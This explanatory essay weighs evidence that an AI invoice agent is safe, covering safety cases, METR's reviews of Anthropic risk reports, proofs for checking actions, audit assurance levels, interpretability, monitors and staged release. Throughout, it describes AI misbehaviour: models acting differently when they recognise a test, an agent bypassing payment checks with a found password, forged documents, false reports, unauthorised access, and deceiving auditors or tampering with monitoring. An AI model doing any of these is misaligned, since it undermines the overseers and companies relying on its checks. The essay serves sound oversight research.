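| Payments cannot lose the company more than 100,000 euros in a month | Inspection of the banking software and access rights | A way round the software |
| Bad months are rare | One failure in 300 simulated months | An office unlike the simulated ones |
| The accountant finds serious errors at the end of the month | Wrong entries that the certifier planted in earlier ledgers, and how many the accountant found | An accountant who checks less carefully when nobody is testing |
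| The agent can do no other serious harm | A review of everything its email and ledger access would allow | A harm that nobody thought of |

The last two rows go beyond the certificate. The safety case adds little evidence, but it lets critics challenge a particular step in the argument. It can also show how demanding a wide claim is, since all four smaller claims have to be true. If the company is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

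Anthropic's risk reports have a similar structure. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that the assessment applied to future models within a specified scope, which is a wider claim than the one in the invoice agent's certificate.

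METR has reviewed several of these reports, with mixed results. In March, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report about AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

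The next report, from August, had a problem that an outside reader could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

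### Proofs about the software that checks actions

Anyone can check some kinds of evidence. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof to an important action, such as approving an invoice, before anyone carries it out. The proof shows that the action satisfies a written rule, and the recipient can check it without trusting the agent.

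The method turns the rule into arithmetic, with zero for "satisfied" and any positive number for "broken". Suppose the invoice agent may pay only two registered accounts, with numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂, and at most 5,000 euros at a time. Let *a* be the account in a payment request, and let *L* be 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it is not. The rule becomes

(*a* − *r*₁)²(*a* − *r*₂)² + *L*.

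The product is zero if the account matches either registered account. Neither part can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the account and the amount are both acceptable. With registered accounts 12 and 15, a payment of 4,000 euros to account 12 gives 0. The same payment to account 13 gives 4, and a payment of 6,000 euros to account 12 gives 1.

The agent, or a program working with it, then produces a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero. The bank can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing all the data. If the bank can see the amount and the account number, it can compare them with the rule itself, so the proof adds little. The proof would help more if the rule required a matching purchase order that the company wanted to keep confidential.

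A valid proof can be relied on only if the cryptography is sound, the parties manage its settings properly, and the program that translates the rule into arithmetic has no bugs. The data must also be true. If the agent supplies a forged delivery note, the proof can show that the note satisfies the rule but not that the goods arrived.

Engineers can also prove properties of the checking software itself. Gabbay mentions seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. A similar proof for the payment program could establish that it never forwards a request that breaks the rule. This would cover every possible request, whereas the certifier's test showed only that the program blocked 500 attempts. But the proof would not cover payments that bypass the program, such as one the agent makes on the bank's website with a password it found.

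Neither kind of proof can show that the rule is the right one. If the rule limits each payment to 5,000 euros but doesn't limit the total, the agent can pay out a million euros in 200 payments, each with a valid proof. The company can add a monthly limit, but only if someone notices that it is missing. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and concludes that mathematics and cryptography alone cannot close it. The proposal is also at an early stage. In June 2026, Gabbay was still working on an implementation and planned to test later how much computing the proofs require.

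### Audits of AI developers

Nobody can write a rule like this for most of what a model's developer does, such as testing a new version properly or reporting its failures. The supplier of the invoice agent rents its model and has to trust the developer to do these things, but an outside auditor could check whether it does.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to accept from the company without verifying.

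| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | The model through its normal interface, in several versions and with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; a little internal information | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
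| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal outputs, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Direct evidence that the company follows its policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
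| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, and several separate audit teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

AAL-2 would help the invoice agent's certifier most directly. At that level, the auditors check that the model they examine is the one the company deploys, which a supplier that rents the model cannot do. They also repeat some of the developer's tests. An audit at any level could still leave the agent's error rate unknown, because the auditors would not examine ledgers.

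Brundage and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, a million dollars or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. Few suppliers of office agents could pay that, but thousands of them could rely on one audit of the company whose model they all use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and AIUC, and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits.)

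An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to be tied to stated conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should require a new audit.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Access can vary widely even between the same two organisations, as it did in METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests itself, and Anthropic could edit the summary. This looks much like AAL-1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,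 Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The assessment METR published in November was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its duration and its access to staff and records. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

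METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

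The rest of the case depends largely on evidence the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

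Certifiers usually publish their conclusions without most of the evidence, so redaction alone does not make an audit worthless. METR helped readers by disclosing that the missing evidence mattered. But readers still have to trust METR, which depends on developers for access and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body should receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. Such a body could have checked METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

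Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between its input and output. They could in principle determine why the agent behaved well, which tests leave open.

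Earlier tools for reading a model's activations produced complex output that still needed interpretation, so in May 2026 Anthropic introduced one that turns activations into ordinary text (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning shows less about newer models than it did about older ones. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate why models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems.

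Suppose the provider of the invoice agent's model examined its activations during the 300 simulated months and, in 270 of them, found signs that the model had recognised a test. If the one bad month was among the other 30, the certifier should base the failure rate on those 30 months. That gives 3.3%, with a 95% interval that extends to about 17%, compared with an upper end of 1.8% on the original certificate. Finding no such signs would be much weaker evidence, unless the provider knew how often its tool misses them.

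The invoice agent's supplier could not do this analysis on a rented model. The evidence would have to come from the provider, which has an interest in the result, or from an auditor with full access to the model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both given up fully explaining models as their main near-term goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at DeepMind had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

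Even a fairly accurate monitor can be a poor main defence when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose the invoice agent makes a false statement in one of every 10,000 reports to the accountant, and a monitor detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of honest reports. In a million reports, it would catch 90 false ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A company could still use the monitor to select reports for a person to check, but if it blocked every flagged payment, it would mostly block good ones.

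### Records from gradual release

Only actual use can reveal a harm nobody thought to test for. In a staged release, the supplier starts with a few customers and adds more only if the records look good. This resembles the acne-prescribing scheme, in which doctors gradually checked less. The stages limit the damage from an early failure and produce evidence from real offices.

Suppose the supplier releases the invoice agent to ten offices for three months, then to 100 for three months, then to 1,000 for six months. Suppose also that a particular combination of software and supplier emails makes the agent delete a year of records, on average once in 10,000 office-months.

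| By the end of | Total experience | Chance that it has happened at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (10 offices) | 30 office-months | 0.3% |
| Stage 2 (100 offices) | 330 office-months | 3% |
| Stage 3 (1,000 offices) | 6,330 office-months | 47% |

The fault would more likely than not go undetected through a year of careful release. If the supplier then sold the agent to 10,000 offices, the fault would occur about once a month. A clean record after all three stages would support only the claim that the fault occurs in fewer than one in about 2,100 office-months, at 95% confidence. If the supplier hears about only one case in five, that limit rises to one in about 420.

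Rare harms can also go unnoticed for months. Unauthorised access by Claude in January, for example, came to light only in August. A misdirected payment might go unnoticed until the supplier who should have received it complains. Some harms do not begin until the agent is widely used, since fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that only ten offices use.

The record also has to be about the product being certified. If the supplier replaces its language model every four months, a year of staged release covers three different models, and only the last four months are direct evidence about the current one.

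Incident reports can show a certifier what to add to the next test. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions by Claude, during evaluations and in internal use. Such reports cannot establish an error rate unless the certifier also knows how often people used the system and how many incidents went unreported.

### Does weak evidence add up?

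These sources all have gaps, but the gaps only partly overlap. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluating isolated models and systems is not enough, and want research into an organisation-wide safety case that combines different kinds of evidence. A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose the invoice agent sometimes records delivery checks that it never made, and that tests, an audit, an examination of the model's activations, customers' records and an inspector's review would each miss this 30% of the time. If they miss it independently, the chance that all five do is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

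Sceptics can reply that the sources are rarely independent. Suppose each of the five misses the fault 30% of the time overall, but there is a 10% chance of a shared error that makes them all miss it. Even if they are otherwise independent, the chance that all five miss it is just over 10%, about 40 times higher than if they were fully independent. Adding a sixth or seventh source with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

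Different sources of evidence about an AI agent seem likely to share errors. A model that recognises tests may look good in the supplier's tests, in an auditor's tests and in a closely watched trial. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment assessments in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. The sources may also draw on the same information. In METR's September assessment, the benchmark scores, the questionnaire answers and the interview all came from Anthropic, so a mistake in Anthropic's understanding could have affected all three. Assessors also increasingly use AI for their own work. METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic to analyse data, and an auditor who uses the model being examined may miss the same problems the model misses.

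Some evidence is weak because it measures something other than what the claim is about. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress had increased by a factor of about two. More responses would have made the poll average more precise, but not a better measure of how fast the models were improving.

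The sceptics seem right when several sources of evidence all depend on the model behaving naturally while someone watches. Combining evidence works better when the sources fail for different reasons. For example, an inspection of the bank's payment limits does not depend on whether the model recognised a test. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues propose separate audit teams "with no shared dependencies", but they consider that level infeasible today.

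A certifier can measure some of the overlap with less work by planting faults. It could build 100 faulty versions of the invoice agent and record which faults the tests detect and which a review of the logs detects. If each method misses 30 and their errors are independent, about nine faults should escape both. If 25 escape both, the log review has caught only five of the 30 faults that the tests missed, and the certifier should give it little extra weight for faults of that kind.
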